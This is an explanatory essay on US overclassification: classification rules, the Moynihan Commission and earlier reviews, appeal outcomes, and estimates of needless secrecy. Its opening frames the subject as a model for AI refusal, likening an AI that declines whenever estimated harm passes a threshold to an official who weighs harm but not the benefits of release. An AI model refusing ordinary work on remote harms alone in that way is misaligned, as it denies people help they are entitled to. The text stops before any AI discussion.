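# Overclassification: the evidence, its costs to science and security, and what it predicts for AI refusal

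## What is overclassification, and how does information become secret?

Overclassification means withholding government information that does not need to be secret. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where officials mark documents Confidential, Secret or Top Secret to protect national security. Official reviews have reported for some seventy years that too many documents are marked. Michael D. Thomas directs the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the body in the National Archives that oversees classification across the executive branch. In a letter to the president at the front of ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), he counted overclassification among the "longstanding systemic issues" that erode public trust and put national security at risk. The American record is also relevant to designers of AI systems, who have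 to decide when a machine should decline to answer. A machine that refuses whenever estimated harm passes some threshold is in a position rather like a classifying official's.

Almost all American classification rules come from the president. Congress has legislated on nuclear weapons information, but Lauren Harper complains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) that it has otherwise left secrecy to executive orders. President Barack Obama set the current rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force in December 2026. National Security Council staff began an overhaul in June 2022, but two years of meetings between agencies produced no new policy. Thomas's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (ISOO, August 2026) still names Obama's order as the source of the rules,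 and the appeal rulings ISOO posted that autumn cite sections of that order.

Suppose in March 2015 a Navy office finishes a six-page memo about the coastal radar at an American naval base. The radar loses small boats in heavy rain. Fishing crews in the area assume the base would spot them in a storm, but it often would not.

### The decision to classify

Only certain officials may decide that a new piece of information is secret. This first decision is called original classification, and in fiscal year 2024 agencies told ISOO of 1,661 people with the authority to make it. Say that the head of the Navy office is one of them. Under Obama's order, she may classify the memo only if four conditions hold:

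1. She has the authority to classify.
2. The government owns, produced or controls the information.
3. The information falls into one of eight subject categories, among them weapons systems, intelligence sources, foreign relations and the vulnerabilities of installations.
4. Its unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security", and she can identify or describe that damage.

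The fourth condition is the damage standard, which also determines the level of secrecy. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "damage", Secret if "serious damage", and Top Secret if "exceptionally grave damage". A hostile crew that read the memo could wait for bad weather and bring a boat up to the pier. The head of the office thinks that would be serious damage and marks the memo Secret.

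She puts her name or an identifier on the memo and marks which portions are secret, so that a table of public rainfall figures stays unclassified. She must also give a reason, but citing the subject category is enough. She has to be able to describe the damage, though she need not write the description on the document. She then sets a date or event at which the secrecy will end, such as the replacement of the radar. If she cannot name an earlier one, the default is ten years, which she may extend to 25. She chooses 25, so the memo should be declassified in March 2040.

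She has not had to think about the fishing crews at any point. The damage standard concerns only harm, and none of the four conditions requires an official to consider what good release might do. Obama's order defines damage as harm to national defense or foreign relations, taking into account the information's "sensitivity, value, utility, and provenance". Officials use those factors to estimate the harm and don't have to weigh it against the memo's value to people at sea.

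That kind of weighing can happen only later, when an official reviews a secret for possible release. Even then, the order presumes that information that still meets the standard still needs protection. In "some exceptional cases" the agency head, or the senior official who runs the agency's classification program, may decide that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. The decision is discretionary, and Obama specified that this power gives nobody a right to go to court.

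One rule does favor openness. An official with "significant doubt about the need to classify" information must leave it unclassified, and one who is unsure which of two levels to use must pick the lower. Obama added that the first instruction does not change the criteria or create a right that a court could enforce. The rule probably does less than it appears to, because on the most natural reading it covers only doubt about whether the conditions for classification are met. The head of the Navy office has no doubt that a hostile crew could use the memo, so on that reading the rule would not apply, even if she suspects that release would do far more good than harm. The four conditions allow classification but never require it, so she may still leave the memo unclassified, though nothing in the order encourages her to do so.

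Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material for them are secret from the moment they exist, even if no official has looked at them, and stay secret until the government decides to release them. Such data are called "born classified", and Obama's order leaves them to the Act.

### Copies and readers

In 2018 an analyst at another office writes a survey of coastal defenses and uses two sentences from the radar memo. The analyst has no authority to classify anything originally, but doesn't need it to mark the survey secret. Marking a new document secret because it repeats or draws on information already classified is derivative classification, and ISOO notes that people with a security clearance can generally do it. The analyst does not reassess the damage. Obama's order requires derivative classifiers to respect the original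 decision and carry its markings forward. If a document has several sources, they must apply the longest period of secrecy among them. If another source for the survey stays secret until 2042, so does the survey, including the two sentences about the radar, even though the memo they came from would be declassified in 2040.

Nearly all classification is derivative. Harper's Knight First Amendment Institute piece gives the last government-wide counts, for 2017, of 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. ISOO stopped publishing such totals because the agencies' data were so poor and inconsistent, which makes the ratio reliable only to an order of magnitude. Even so, it means one mistaken original decision can be repeated in many later documents whose writers have no duty to reconsider it.

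An analyst can also work from a classification guide, an agency's list of which facts on a subject are secret, at what level and for how long. ISOO examined nine guides in fiscal year 2024 and found that three gave no specific reasons for classification or were not authoritative enough, which left the decision to whoever was using them. An analyst may also create a secret by combining facts that are individually public, because officials can classify a compilation if it reveals something that the separate facts do not and that meets the damage standard.

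Obama's order sets three conditions for reading the memo: an agency must have found the person eligible, the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person must have a need to know. Need-to-know means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires the information for an authorized government function. A Coast Guard officer who plans rescues along the same shore may hold a Secret clearance and still never see the memo, because nobody in the Navy office has thought of rescue planning as a reason to show it, and she cannot easily ask for a document she does not know exists. Obama did instruct agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who meet the three conditions, and he allowed agency heads to share it with people who do not when lives are in imminent danger.

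Under the order, cleared readers who think a marking is wrong are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, and agencies must protect them from retribution. If the agency rejects the challenge, they can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), the highest administrative appeal body for disputes over secrecy. In fiscal year 2024, ISOO recorded one such appeal in the whole government. It came from someone at the National Security Agency, and the panel upheld the agency's decision.

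### Dates, requests and appeals

Classification can end on the date marked on the document. Records of permanent historical value are also declassified automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them, unless the agency head claims one of nine exemptions. These exemptions cover such things as human intelligence sources, codes and active war plans, and some last 50 or 75 years. Obama also ordered officials to declassify information as soon as it stops meeting the standard, but this duty is hard to rely on because somebody has to notice the change. If the Navy replaces the radar in 2022, the memo may well fail the damage standard from that day, but it will probably stay in its safe with 2040 written on it. Under the order, a leak would not automatically declassify the memo either.

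A local reporter hears about the old radar and asks for the memo in 2026. She can request it under the Freedom of Information Act and can challenge a refusal in court. Or she can ask for a mandatory declassification review under Obama's order, which requires the agency to check whether the information still meets the standard and to declassify it if it does not. She must describe the document well enough for the Navy to find it, which can be hard if its title is secret. If other agencies have a stake in the contents, the Navy sends them copies to review. In some cases an agency may refuse even to confirm that a record exists.

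Suppose the Navy refuses, saying that the new radar shares parts with the old one. The reporter appeals within the Navy, loses, and takes the case to ISCAP. The panel has one senior official each from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the National Security Advisor's staff and the office that heads the intelligence agencies. The CIA may add a temporary member when its own information is at issue. The panel's ruling binds the whole government, and only the president can overturn it. If an agency head appeals to the president, the document stays secret during the appeal.

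The panel does order releases. In fiscal year 2024 it opened a set of documents from the Kennedy Presidential Library about American involvement in Laos in 1961 that the government had previously withheld in full. In March 2026, according to Larry D. Clark, who posts the panel's decisions for ISOO, it released Navy situation reports from Operation Urgent Fury, the 1983 American invasion of Grenada, and declassified four of the five completely. The panel also keeps some very old papers secret. ISOO reported in 2026 that the panel had kept a 1963 telegram entirely secret because it concerned human intelligence.

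The reporter's main difficulty would be the wait. In fiscal year 2024, by ISOO's count, the panel decided 14 appeals over requests like hers and closed another 44 without a ruling, while 34 new ones arrived and about 1,200 waited. At that pace the backlog shrinks by 24 cases a year and takes fifty years to clear, so her turn might come after the memo's own date in 2040. In August 2026 the backlog was still more than 1,200. Thomas calls the panel the "court of last resort", but wrote in the ISOO announcement of new procedures that more than half of these cases were there because an agency had missed its deadline for an answer.

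### Two senses of the word

In October 2010 Obama signed the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* (2010) discusses alongside the executive order. The Act does not define "overclassification", although people use the word for two quite different things.

Sometimes they mean that an official has broken the rules. Suppose the last page of the radar memo records two warnings from the manufacturer that the office ignored, and the head of the office marks the page Secret to spare herself embarrassment. A hostile crew would learn nothing useful from the page, so it doesn't meet the damage standard. Obama also expressly prohibited classifying information to prevent embarrassment, to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs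 no protection. Most violations presumably come from habit or from carelessly copying an old marking.

At other times, people use the word to mean that an official followed rules that are too broad. The pages about the radar's blindness in rain meet the standard for secrecy, since an enemy could use them. But suppose the chance of such an attack is remote, and every winter a crew stays out in a storm because it trusts the base to see its position on radar. Keeping the pages secret then does more harm than good, even though the head of the office has done nothing wrong.

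An inspector who compares the memo with the order can catch the embarrassing page but has to pass the rest. Measured error rates come mostly from reviews of this kind, so they provide little evidence about overclassification in the second sense. The two senses also need different remedies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute piece, Harper proposes financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, which could deter rule-breaking but would not help the fishing crews. Harper also wants a task force to define "damage to the national security" strictly. That might help the crews if the new definition excluded remote or minor harms, but it still would not require anyone to consider the benefits of release.

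Overclassification in the second sense is also much harder to prove in a particular case. Someone has to estimate both the harm and the benefit of release, usually without having seen either happen. The Navy could answer that one successful attack on the pier would do more harm than many winters of storms, and an outsider without access to the threat reports would struggle to show that it was wrong.

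## What did the Moynihan Commission and earlier reviews find?

Outsiders can rarely prove that a particular secret does more harm than good, but seven official bodies tried to judge the secrecy system as a whole between 1956 and 1997. The last was the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, usually called the Moynihan Commission after its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York. *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*, an appendix to the commission's report, summarizes the six earlier reviews.

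| Year | Review | Who set it up | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Coolidge Committee | Charles Wilson, Secretary of Defense | The system was "sound in concept", but overclassification had reached "serious proportions" |
| 1957 | Wright Commission | Congress | Overclassification was itself a danger to national security |
| 1958 | Moss Subcommittee | House Government Operations Committee | The Defense Department overclassified largely because it punished people for classifying too little but not for classifying too much |
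| 1970 | Seitz Task Force | Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body | The system needed "major surgery", above all in science and technology |
| 1985 | Stilwell Commission | Caspar Weinberger, Secretary of Defense | Decisions to classify received "little scrutiny" |
| 1994 | Joint Security Commission | William Perry, Secretary of Defense, and R. James Woolsey, Director of Central Intelligence | The security system had become unacceptably inefficient, inequitable and costly |
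| 1997 | Moynihan Commission | Congress | Officials classified more than national security required, and the system neither protected nor released information well |

Four of the seven reviews came out of the defense and intelligence establishment, whose leaders sometimes had goals other than finding excess secrecy. Wilson wanted to stop leaks, and Weinberger wanted to find "systemic vulnerabilities". Even the Wright Commission, which Congress created, proposed making it a crime for journalists to disclose classified information. People with these aims had little reason to exaggerate overclassification, so their complaints carry more weight than the same complaints from a newspaper.

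The reviews agreed less about causes and remedies. The Coolidge Committee blamed vague standards and a failure to punish offenders, whereas the Stilwell Commission thought the policy was adequate but officials carried it out badly. The reviewers also used "overclassification" in both senses. The Moss Subcommittee wanted to discipline people who overclassified, which is reasonable only if those people broke the rules. The Wright Commission complained that overclassification slowed scientific and technological progress, and secrets that meet the damage standard can also slow it.

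### The Commission's members and sources

Congress created the Moynihan Commission in a law that President Bill Clinton signed in April 1994. *Managing Secrecy*, a Congressional Research Service study (Relyea, 1998), quotes the commission's instructions. It was to examine "the extensive classification of information", recommend ways to reduce the volume and so better protect whatever deserved to stay secret, and review security clearances. Congress had therefore already assumed that officials classified too much, and didn't really ask the commission whether they did.

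Clinton chose four of the Commission's twelve members, and the Democratic and Republican leaders in each house of Congress chose two apiece. The vice chairman was Larry Combest, a Republican congressman from Texas who also chaired the House intelligence committee for part of the Commission's life. Other members included Senator Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, and John Podesta, a Clinton aide. John Deutch was Director of Central Intelligence for much of the Commission's life, and Martin Faga had run the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates spy satellites. All twelve approved the 16 recommendations in the final *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997). Deutch and Faga had access to the kind of threat reports that outsiders never see, so their agreement is hard to attribute to ignorance of the dangers.

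Judging by its *List of Commission Meetings and Programs*, the Moynihan Commission based its findings on testimony, documents and the judgment of experienced people. The staff met people from more than ninety organizations, including the CIA, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Coca-Cola Company, and more than 200 other individuals. Commissioners held roundtables with defense contractors in Texas and Maryland and another on public access at the National Archives. One commissioner, the journalist Ellen Hume, went with staff to two federal prisons to interview convicted spies. The staff also looked at about a hundred classified documents at the National Security Agency. The list includes no study in which reviewers drew documents at random and checked them against the damage standard.

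### Secrecy as a form of regulation

The Commission's most original argument was that secrecy is a kind of government regulation. In *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan traced the idea to the German sociologist Max Weber, who held that bureaucracies normally work in secret and govern by making rules. Most rules tell citizens how to behave, so the government has to publish them. It began printing its regulations in the Federal Register in 1935. In 1946 Congress gave citizens procedures for challenging regulations in court, and in 1966 it gave them access to government files. Secrecy rules limit what citizens may know, and nobody tells them what is being withheld. Moynihan therefore called secrecy the "ultimate mode" of regulation, and wanted Congress to bring it under law as Congress had done with other regulation.

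The Moynihan Commission as a whole preferred the phrase "secrecy by regulation". Presidents had made the rules in six executive orders since 1951, apart from the laws on nuclear information and on intelligence sources and methods. Agency representatives had largely written those orders in closed meetings, although the public could comment on the 1978 and 1995 orders. An official who took part in one such effort complained that there were "no institutional advocates for reform" among the agencies.

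Classification rules set by executive order tended not to last. Every president who took the White House back for his party, except John F. Kennedy, issued a new order. Officials who disliked an order could wait for the next one. President Jimmy Carter's declassification rules never fully took effect before President Ronald Reagan cut them back. When the Commission's staff reviewed documents at the National Security Agency in 1996, nearly every intelligence report still carried a marking that President Bill Clinton had abolished more than a year before. The agency had put off updating its computers because it expected further changes and wanted to make them all at once.

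The comparison with regulation explains fairly well why the rules are unstable and why the people who write them hear so little from anyone else. It does not prove that there is too much secrecy, since a regulator can also regulate too little, but it does suggest that too much secrecy will be harder to notice than too little. A factory owner who finds a safety rule too expensive can complain to a member of Congress, but the fishing crews who trust the Navy's old radar cannot complain about a memo they do not know exists.

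### How classifiers decide

*Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's report, describes how many officials merged the subject-category test with the damage test and classified everything in the listed categories. They had some excuse, because under Reagan's order, in force from 1982 to 1995, information that met both tests "shall be classified". Clinton changed "shall" to "may" and told officials not to classify when they had significant doubt, but the habit continued. The Commission called it a "default" to classification, in which people classified "more by rote than by reason".

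Some of the examples are rather silly. At one intelligence agency, a memo inviting employees' relatives to a "family day" was Confidential because the person who signed it worked under cover. The agency could have left out the name and sent the memo unclassified. Another agency classified the whole agenda for a meeting with the Commission because one inessential word revealed a secret relationship. When the Commission's staff asked why certain briefing slides were classified, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials." Officials also classified routine information about the supply and administration of weapons systems, although the commissioners doubted that releasing it could have done any damage.

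These are all examples of overclassification in the first sense. The name and the word may have deserved protection, but the rest of the family-day memo and of the agenda did not meet the damage standard. The Commission's more important finding, about the second sense, was that classifiers gave less weight to the costs of secrecy than to its benefits. The commissioners thought the official emphasis on damage encouraged this.

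The commissioners also concluded that the system "neither protects nor releases national security information particularly well". They thought a government could do both. If officials stamp nearly everything, readers stop taking the stamps seriously, and guards and safes have to protect trivial papers along with vital ones. The Coolidge Committee had made the same argument in 1956, when it described a system so overloaded that it protected real secrets less well. The argument is plausible, but the commissioners supported it mainly with officials' opinions and did not show that any particular secret had been exposed because there were too many others.

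In 1995, ISOO counted 21,871 original Top Secret designations and 374,244 derivative ones. Moynihan asked whether the government could really have created some 400,000 secrets in one year, any one of which would cause "exceptionally grave damage" if it got out. It almost certainly created fewer, because most of the designations were derivative, meaning they marked documents that repeated information already classified. One fact about a satellite could account for thousands of them. The total reflects how widely Top Secret information circulates on paper and is weak evidence of how much of it deserves the label.

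### Avoiding risk and managing it

The Commission blamed much of the excess on what it called risk avoidance, in which officials try to anticipate and prevent every possible loss. It wanted them to practice risk management instead, concentrating limited resources on the secrets whose loss would do the most harm. The idea came from the Joint Security Commission, which in 1994 had told security managers to estimate what an asset is worth, who threatens it and how vulnerable it is, and then decide how much risk to accept.

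Suppose the head of the Navy office is deciding whether to classify the radar memo. If she wants to avoid all risk, she classifies it simply because a hostile crew could use it. If she wants to manage the risk, she also has to ask how likely anyone is to try, how much harm an attack would do, what it costs to keep the memo locked up, and what the fishing crews would gain from reading it. She might still classify it, but a remote possibility of harm would no longer be enough reason on its own.

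The commissioners proposed that classifiers consider six things besides damage: the cost of protection, the information's vulnerability, the threat to it, the risk of its loss, its value, and the public benefit of release. They thought officials would then sometimes leave information unclassified even though disclosing it might cause damage, because the threat was negligible or protection cost too much. They accepted that some secrets deserve protection whatever the cost.

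The Moynihan Commission did not say how much weight each of its six factors should get. It warned against "complicated mathematical formulas" and hoped that having to think harder would make officials classify less. That may be optimistic, since an official who wants to classify something can consider all six factors and still classify it. The best evidence for the commission's view came from the National Security Council, where staff could not send or print an internal email until they had certified whether it needed classification. A former official said this had contributed to a recent fall in classification there. But that is one person's impression, and the software did not make staff weigh costs. Even the interagency board responsible for security policy had failed to agree on a workable definition of risk management.

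The Commission's "life cycle" proposal extended the same reasoning over time. When officials created a secret, and again at each later stage, they would ask whether the information still needed protection and how much, whether the public's right to know outweighed that need, and what it would cost to protect or declassify the information. The answers can change quickly. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Government Secrecy Act of 1997* (1998), a report on the bill that grew out of the Commission's work, gives the example of an official's travel itinerary, which may need protection only until the trip. Under a life-cycle approach, the Navy would reconsider the radar memo when it replaced the radar, instead of leaving it in a safe until 2040.

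### The proposed law and what became of it

The commissioners doubted that agencies would change on their own, so their first recommendation was a short law to govern classification. It would have worked as follows:

- Officials could classify information only if there was a "demonstrable need" to protect it for national security.
- The standards for classifying would weigh the public benefit of disclosure against the need for protection, and officials in significant doubt would leave the information unclassified.
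- Secrecy would lapse after ten years unless the agency certified, on a current assessment of the risk, that the information still needed it. After 30 years the agency would have to show that release would demonstrably harm a person or ongoing government activities.
- The president would publish proposed classification procedures and let the public comment on them.
- A National Declassification Center would coordinate and oversee declassification across the government.

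The second of these, the balancing test, would have had the largest effect, because it would have required officials to weigh the public interest for every secret from the start.

In May 1997 the four members of Congress on the Commission introduced a bill along these lines in both houses. One obvious weakness, which Relyea pointed out, was that it defined national security as "the national defense or foreign relations of the United States", which is hardly narrower than the phrase it was supposed to clarify. Even so, the Democratic and Republican leaders of the Senate cosponsored it, and in the summer of 1998 the Committee on Governmental Affairs approved an amended version that kept the balancing test. The committee wrote that it was time to end the "executive monopoly" over secrecy.

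The White House objected that September. National Security Advisor Samuel Berger argued in a letter, which Moynihan put into the Congressional Record (*Government Secrecy Reform Act*, 1998), that the balancing test would let judges second-guess the president. If the law required officials to balance harm against public interest, a person who requested a document under the Freedom of Information Act could ask a court to decide whether they had balanced correctly. Berger wanted Congress to remove the test. He also opposed requiring officials to justify each classification decision in writing, which he said would add paperwork and cost. The Commission had some evidence to the contrary, because the CIA and the Department of Energy already required detailed written reasons for original decisions and reported no significant burden.

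Three advocacy groups replied that courts would never release national security information over a president's objection. But they thought the prospect of a lawsuit still made agencies behave better, and pointed out that the CIA had released the total intelligence budget in 1997 only when it had to defend the figure's secrecy in court. Together, these claims suggest that the test would have worked mostly by embarrassing agencies into disclosure, a weaker effect than either its supporters hoped for or Berger feared.

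Representative Lee Hamilton, one of the commissioners, said that removing the test would amount to "gutting the bill". He called secrecy reform "dead in the current Congress", and the Senate Intelligence Committee never took the bill up. Moynihan tried again in January 1999 with *The Government Secrecy Reform Act* (1999), which kept the balancing test but seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it barred an official in significant doubt from classifying new information, but also from declassifying old information.

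The law that finally passed was much smaller. Moynihan introduced a separate bill in October 1999 and weakened it the following spring under pressure from the executive branch. Podesta, by then White House chief of staff, endorsed the result. Steven Aftergood, who ran the Federation of American Scientists' project on secrecy, called it "an extremely modest proposal" in *Statement of Steven Aftergood* (2000). Congress enacted it in December 2000 as the Public Interest Declassification Act, which created a nine-member board. *Statement of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (2000) described the board's main job as advising the president and agencies on which old secrets to review first. Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, described the Commission's main recommendation as "largely ignored".

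### How much the agreement proves

The Commission's own report contains some support for the view that the system may already have been correcting itself. Classification activity in 1995 was at its lowest since ISOO began counting in 1979. The number of people who could classify information originally fell from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s to fewer than 5,400 in 1995.

But a large share of new secrets could still have been needless even as their number fell, and the count was very rough. Agencies extrapolated it from samples and counted a one-page memo the same as a document of several hundred pages. ISOO reported 49 million derivative decisions for 2017, against about 3.5 million actions of all kinds in 1995. The two figures are probably not comparable, but they don't suggest that the decline lasted.

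The lack of a random sample is a more serious problem. The Commission collected estimates of needless classification that ranged from a few percent to about 90 percent, and decided that trying to measure the excess precisely might be futile and would probably not help anyone understand its causes or remedies. This seems too quick. If the true figure is 5 percent, better training might be enough, whereas at 90 percent the government would need to rebuild the system. Without some measurement, nobody can tell whether a reform has worked. The family-day memo is an example of a needless secret, but it doesn't show how common such secrets are, because a determined search could find something equally foolish in any organization with millions of documents.

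The seven reviews were not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The Moynihan commissioners quoted the Coolidge report on their first page and wrote that the Wright Commission's central finding "still rings true today". They took the idea of risk management from the Joint Security Commission, whose chairman was among their first witnesses. If an early panel had misjudged the problem, later ones could easily have repeated its mistake. The reviewers may also all have missed some of the benefits of secrecy, because an attack that secrecy prevented is usually harder to see than a needless classification stamp in a file.

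Still, the reviews were partly independent. They heard new witnesses and worked under different presidents and rules. They could also disagree with their predecessors. In 1995 the Pentagon's inspector general called the department's classification process "fundamentally sound" and denied that needless classification explained the size of its holdings. The Defense Department's own panels had repeatedly found otherwise, which is fairly strong evidence that needless classification was real and persistent, but poor evidence of how common it was.

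The Commission's claim that classifiers neglect the costs of secrecy depends less on this agreement, because anyone can check part of the claim against the rules. Neither Clinton's order nor Obama's later one required officials to consider the benefits of release before classifying information.

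## How much is withheld without need, and how do we know?

The Moynihan Commission thought that measuring needless secrecy might be futile, and nobody has done it properly since. A proper measurement would start with a random sample of everything the government has classified. Even that is out of reach, because agencies don't have to account for most of their classified records, as GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006) pointed out. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits the executive branch for Congress.)

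Estimates of how much is withheld without need range from about 3 percent to 90 percent. They come from officials' guesses, inspections, appeal rulings and a few audits, since no one has measured the total. Much of the disagreement is because people count different things.

### Officials' guesses

The most frequently quoted numbers have the least evidence to support them. Rodney McDaniel, who was executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, estimated that only 10 percent of classification was for the legitimate protection of secrets. The Moynihan Commission printed his estimate in 1997, and it is probably the main source of the claim that 90 percent of secrets are needless. McDaniel had seen many secrets, but he based his estimate on an impression rather than a count. His estimate was also about why officials classify things, and an official can classify a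 document for a bad reason even when a good one exists.

The 50 percent figure comes from Carol Haave, the deputy undersecretary of defense in charge of security. She gave it on August 24, 2004, at a House Subcommittee on National Security hearing published as *Too Many Secrets* (2004). When a member asked her to quantify the problem, she answered, "How about if I say 50-50?" The Washington Times (2004) took her to mean that at least half of what the government classifies each year should not be secret. Secrecy News (2004), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, ran the headline "Half of all secrets are improperly classified, official says".

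GAO later said that Haave's 50 percent estimate included documents marked at too high a level, such as Secret information marked Top Secret. Correcting that mistake would let more people with clearances read the document, but not the public. So the share of documents that Haave thought should be public may have been well below half, and her answer sounds more like a rough starting figure than a calculation.

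Accounts differ on how much of the classified material read by Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, he thought did not need to be secret. Some have him saying half, and others three-quarters, which is the figure people usually repeat. The Commission complained of overclassification in its report but gave no percentage, so both figures depend on accounts of Kean's remarks and are safest read as "a lot". The secrets he read were also an unusual selection, since many concerned a plot that had already succeeded and some had presumably lost their value on the day of the attacks.

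Christopher Shays, who chaired the 2004 hearing, asked whether overclassification was "a 10% problem or a 90% problem", according to later testimony by the National Security Archive (2005), a research group that publishes declassified documents. In his opening remarks, *Statement of Rep. Christopher Shays*, he mentioned estimates that started at 10 percent and said that earlier commissions had all found the excess impossible to quantify.

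These officials have read secrets for years and can reasonably judge whether most of them seem worth keeping, and Haave had little to gain by embarrassing her own department. But silly secrets are easier to remember than dull, justified ones, so the officials' estimates may be too high. For example, the National Security Archive had given Shays's subcommittee a set of declassified documents that included General Pinochet's taste for scotch and pisco sours, which is easier to remember than the contents of a sensibly classified cable. It is also unclear whether the estimates count documents, pages or facts, and whether they cover only secrets that break the rules or also those that follow the rules but do more harm than good.

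### Mistakes in marking

In fiscal year 2024, ISOO inspected five agencies, reviewed 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent of them. Its staff also examined nine classification guides and found eight deficient. Three gave no specific reasons or lacked authority, two had no signature or did not list the right official, two did not include a level for each item, and one did not properly specify when secrecy would end. ISOO does not appear to have published a report for fiscal 2025, so these are the latest figures.

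Most of the errors counted in the 34 percent have little to do with whether information should be secret, so the figure does not measure the share of secrets that are needless. In the most common error, the writer cited "multiple sources" without listing them. Others involved the line that names the classifier or the date on which secrecy ends.

Suppose the analyst who wrote the survey of coastal defenses forgot to list the Navy's radar memo as a source. An inspector would record an error, but the survey would still meet the damage standard because a hostile crew could use the information. Suppose also that the head of the Navy office correctly marked the page she classified to hide the manufacturer's warnings. An inspector who checked only the markings would pass that page.

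The rates of overclassification and incorrect marking can differ widely. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019) describes a review of 21 documents at the U.S. Agency for International Development. Staff had overclassified none of them but had marked only five correctly.

Marking errors still matter somewhat. A reader who can't see which source a secret came from will find its classification hard to challenge, and a wrong declassification date can keep a document secret for years too long. ISOO's inspectors also check whether documents are classified unnecessarily or at the wrong level, but ISOO did not report how many of the 161 failed that check. Even that figure might have been weak evidence, because four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' secrets and the inspectors had trouble finding documents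 to read. One agency had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but most were email replies and forwards.

### What the appeals panel releases

ISCAP, the appeals panel, rules on whether information still needs protection, so its decisions bear much more directly on how much is withheld without need. In fiscal 2024 its 14 decisions on public requests covered 33 documents. The panel released 20 of them in full (61 percent) and 6 in part, so at least some material was released from 79 percent. It upheld the agency on the other 7.

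The panel looks less generous when its releases are counted by page. The documents it released in full contained 140 of the 436 pages, or 32 percent. Another 258 pages were in the six documents it released in part, and ISOO does not say how much of those pages remained secret.

The 2024 rate is also unusually high. According to ISOO totals quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*, the panel decided on 1,195 documents in roughly its first fifteen years. It released 24 percent in full and 40 percent in part, and upheld the agencies on the remaining 36 percent. One large appeal can swing a year's figures, and 18 of the 33 documents in 2024 came from one request about Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War.

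These rulings are good evidence that agencies keep some secrets too long, because the people overruling them are senior officials from the security agencies and other departments. But the 61 percent release rate, and even the 24 percent one, can't be assumed to hold for secrets in general.

The documents the panel releases are old. Its releases in 2026 included a memo of a conversation with President Eisenhower about Laos and a Soviet military directive from 1977. Secrets usually lose value with age, so releasing a document decades later doesn't show that the original classifier was wrong to protect it.

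Requesters also choose what to appeal. According to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024), a small group of researchers files most of the appeals, which narrows the range of issues the panel sees. They presumably ask for records that interest historians and skip the routine technical papers that may make up much of the classified total. Experienced requesters may be good at spotting records with little reason to stay secret, which would bias the release rate upward, but agencies have often released the easiest material before a case reaches the panel, which would bias it downward.

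Some of the documents never received a considered refusal. *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026) explains that a requester can go to the panel if an agency takes more than a year to answer a request, or more than 180 days to answer an internal appeal, and that more than half of the pending cases got there this way. If the panel releases such a document, it may be correcting an agency's neglect rather than a judgment that the document should stay secret.

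The panel is also too slow to build a better sample. At 14 decisions a year, it would need about 86 years to rule on its backlog, even if nobody filed another appeal. The backlog may clear sooner, but only if cases are closed without a ruling, and those cases provide no evidence about whether the secrecy was needed.

### What the inspectors general found

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required the inspector general of each department with original classification authority to examine its classification program by September 2013 and again by September 2016. Thirteen inspectors general reviewed 3,797 documents and emails. Unlike the appeals panel, they mostly looked at fairly recent documents that nobody had asked to see, which makes their reviews better evidence about everyday classification.

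The results below come from the council's summary, apart from the count of marking errors at Justice, which Courthouse News reported.

| Department | Year | Documents reviewed | Overclassified | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 2013 | 220 | 23 (10%), including other misclassification | 70% had some discrepancy |
| Energy | 2013 | 231 | No separate figure | 65% had some error |
| Energy | 2016 | 232 | Up to 17 (7%) | 153 marking errors |
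| State | 2013 | 34 | 1 (3%) | The writer had not taken the required training |
| Justice | 2013 | 141 | Some, but no rate | 357 marking errors |
| Homeland Security | 2013 | 372 | No figure | 59 marking errors |
| Transportation | 2016 | 70 | About 7.5% in one component, 3.5% in another | 67% had marking errors |

Inspectors who gave a rate of overclassification put it at about 10 percent or less. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2013) gave no rate but found no sign of widespread misclassification. It concluded that the department's policies were sound but badly administered.

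Some of these samples are too small to support firm conclusions. The one overclassified document in the State Department's sample was a telegram that contained nothing secret, but its author had copied the markings from an earlier one. Even if a tenth of the department's documents had been overclassified, a random sample of 34 would include one or none about 13 percent of the time. The Defense sample is more informative. If it was random, the true rate was probably between 6 and 15 percent.

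Overclassification may be worse in email. Every email that the Defense inspectors reviewed in 2013 had an error in marking or classification, often because the writer accepted the software's default marking. A classified email system at the Energy Department automatically gave every message the highest marking the system allowed. Such a system must overclassify a lot of trivial email, but the summary gives no separate rate for email.

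The Energy inspectors' 2016 review also found no document classified too low and as many as 17 with major errors such as overclassification. This suggests staff err mostly toward secrecy, though the inspectors examined only classified documents and so could not have found one that should have been secret but had no marking. Reviews of this kind will nearly always find more over-withholding than under-withholding.

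### Why critics get higher numbers

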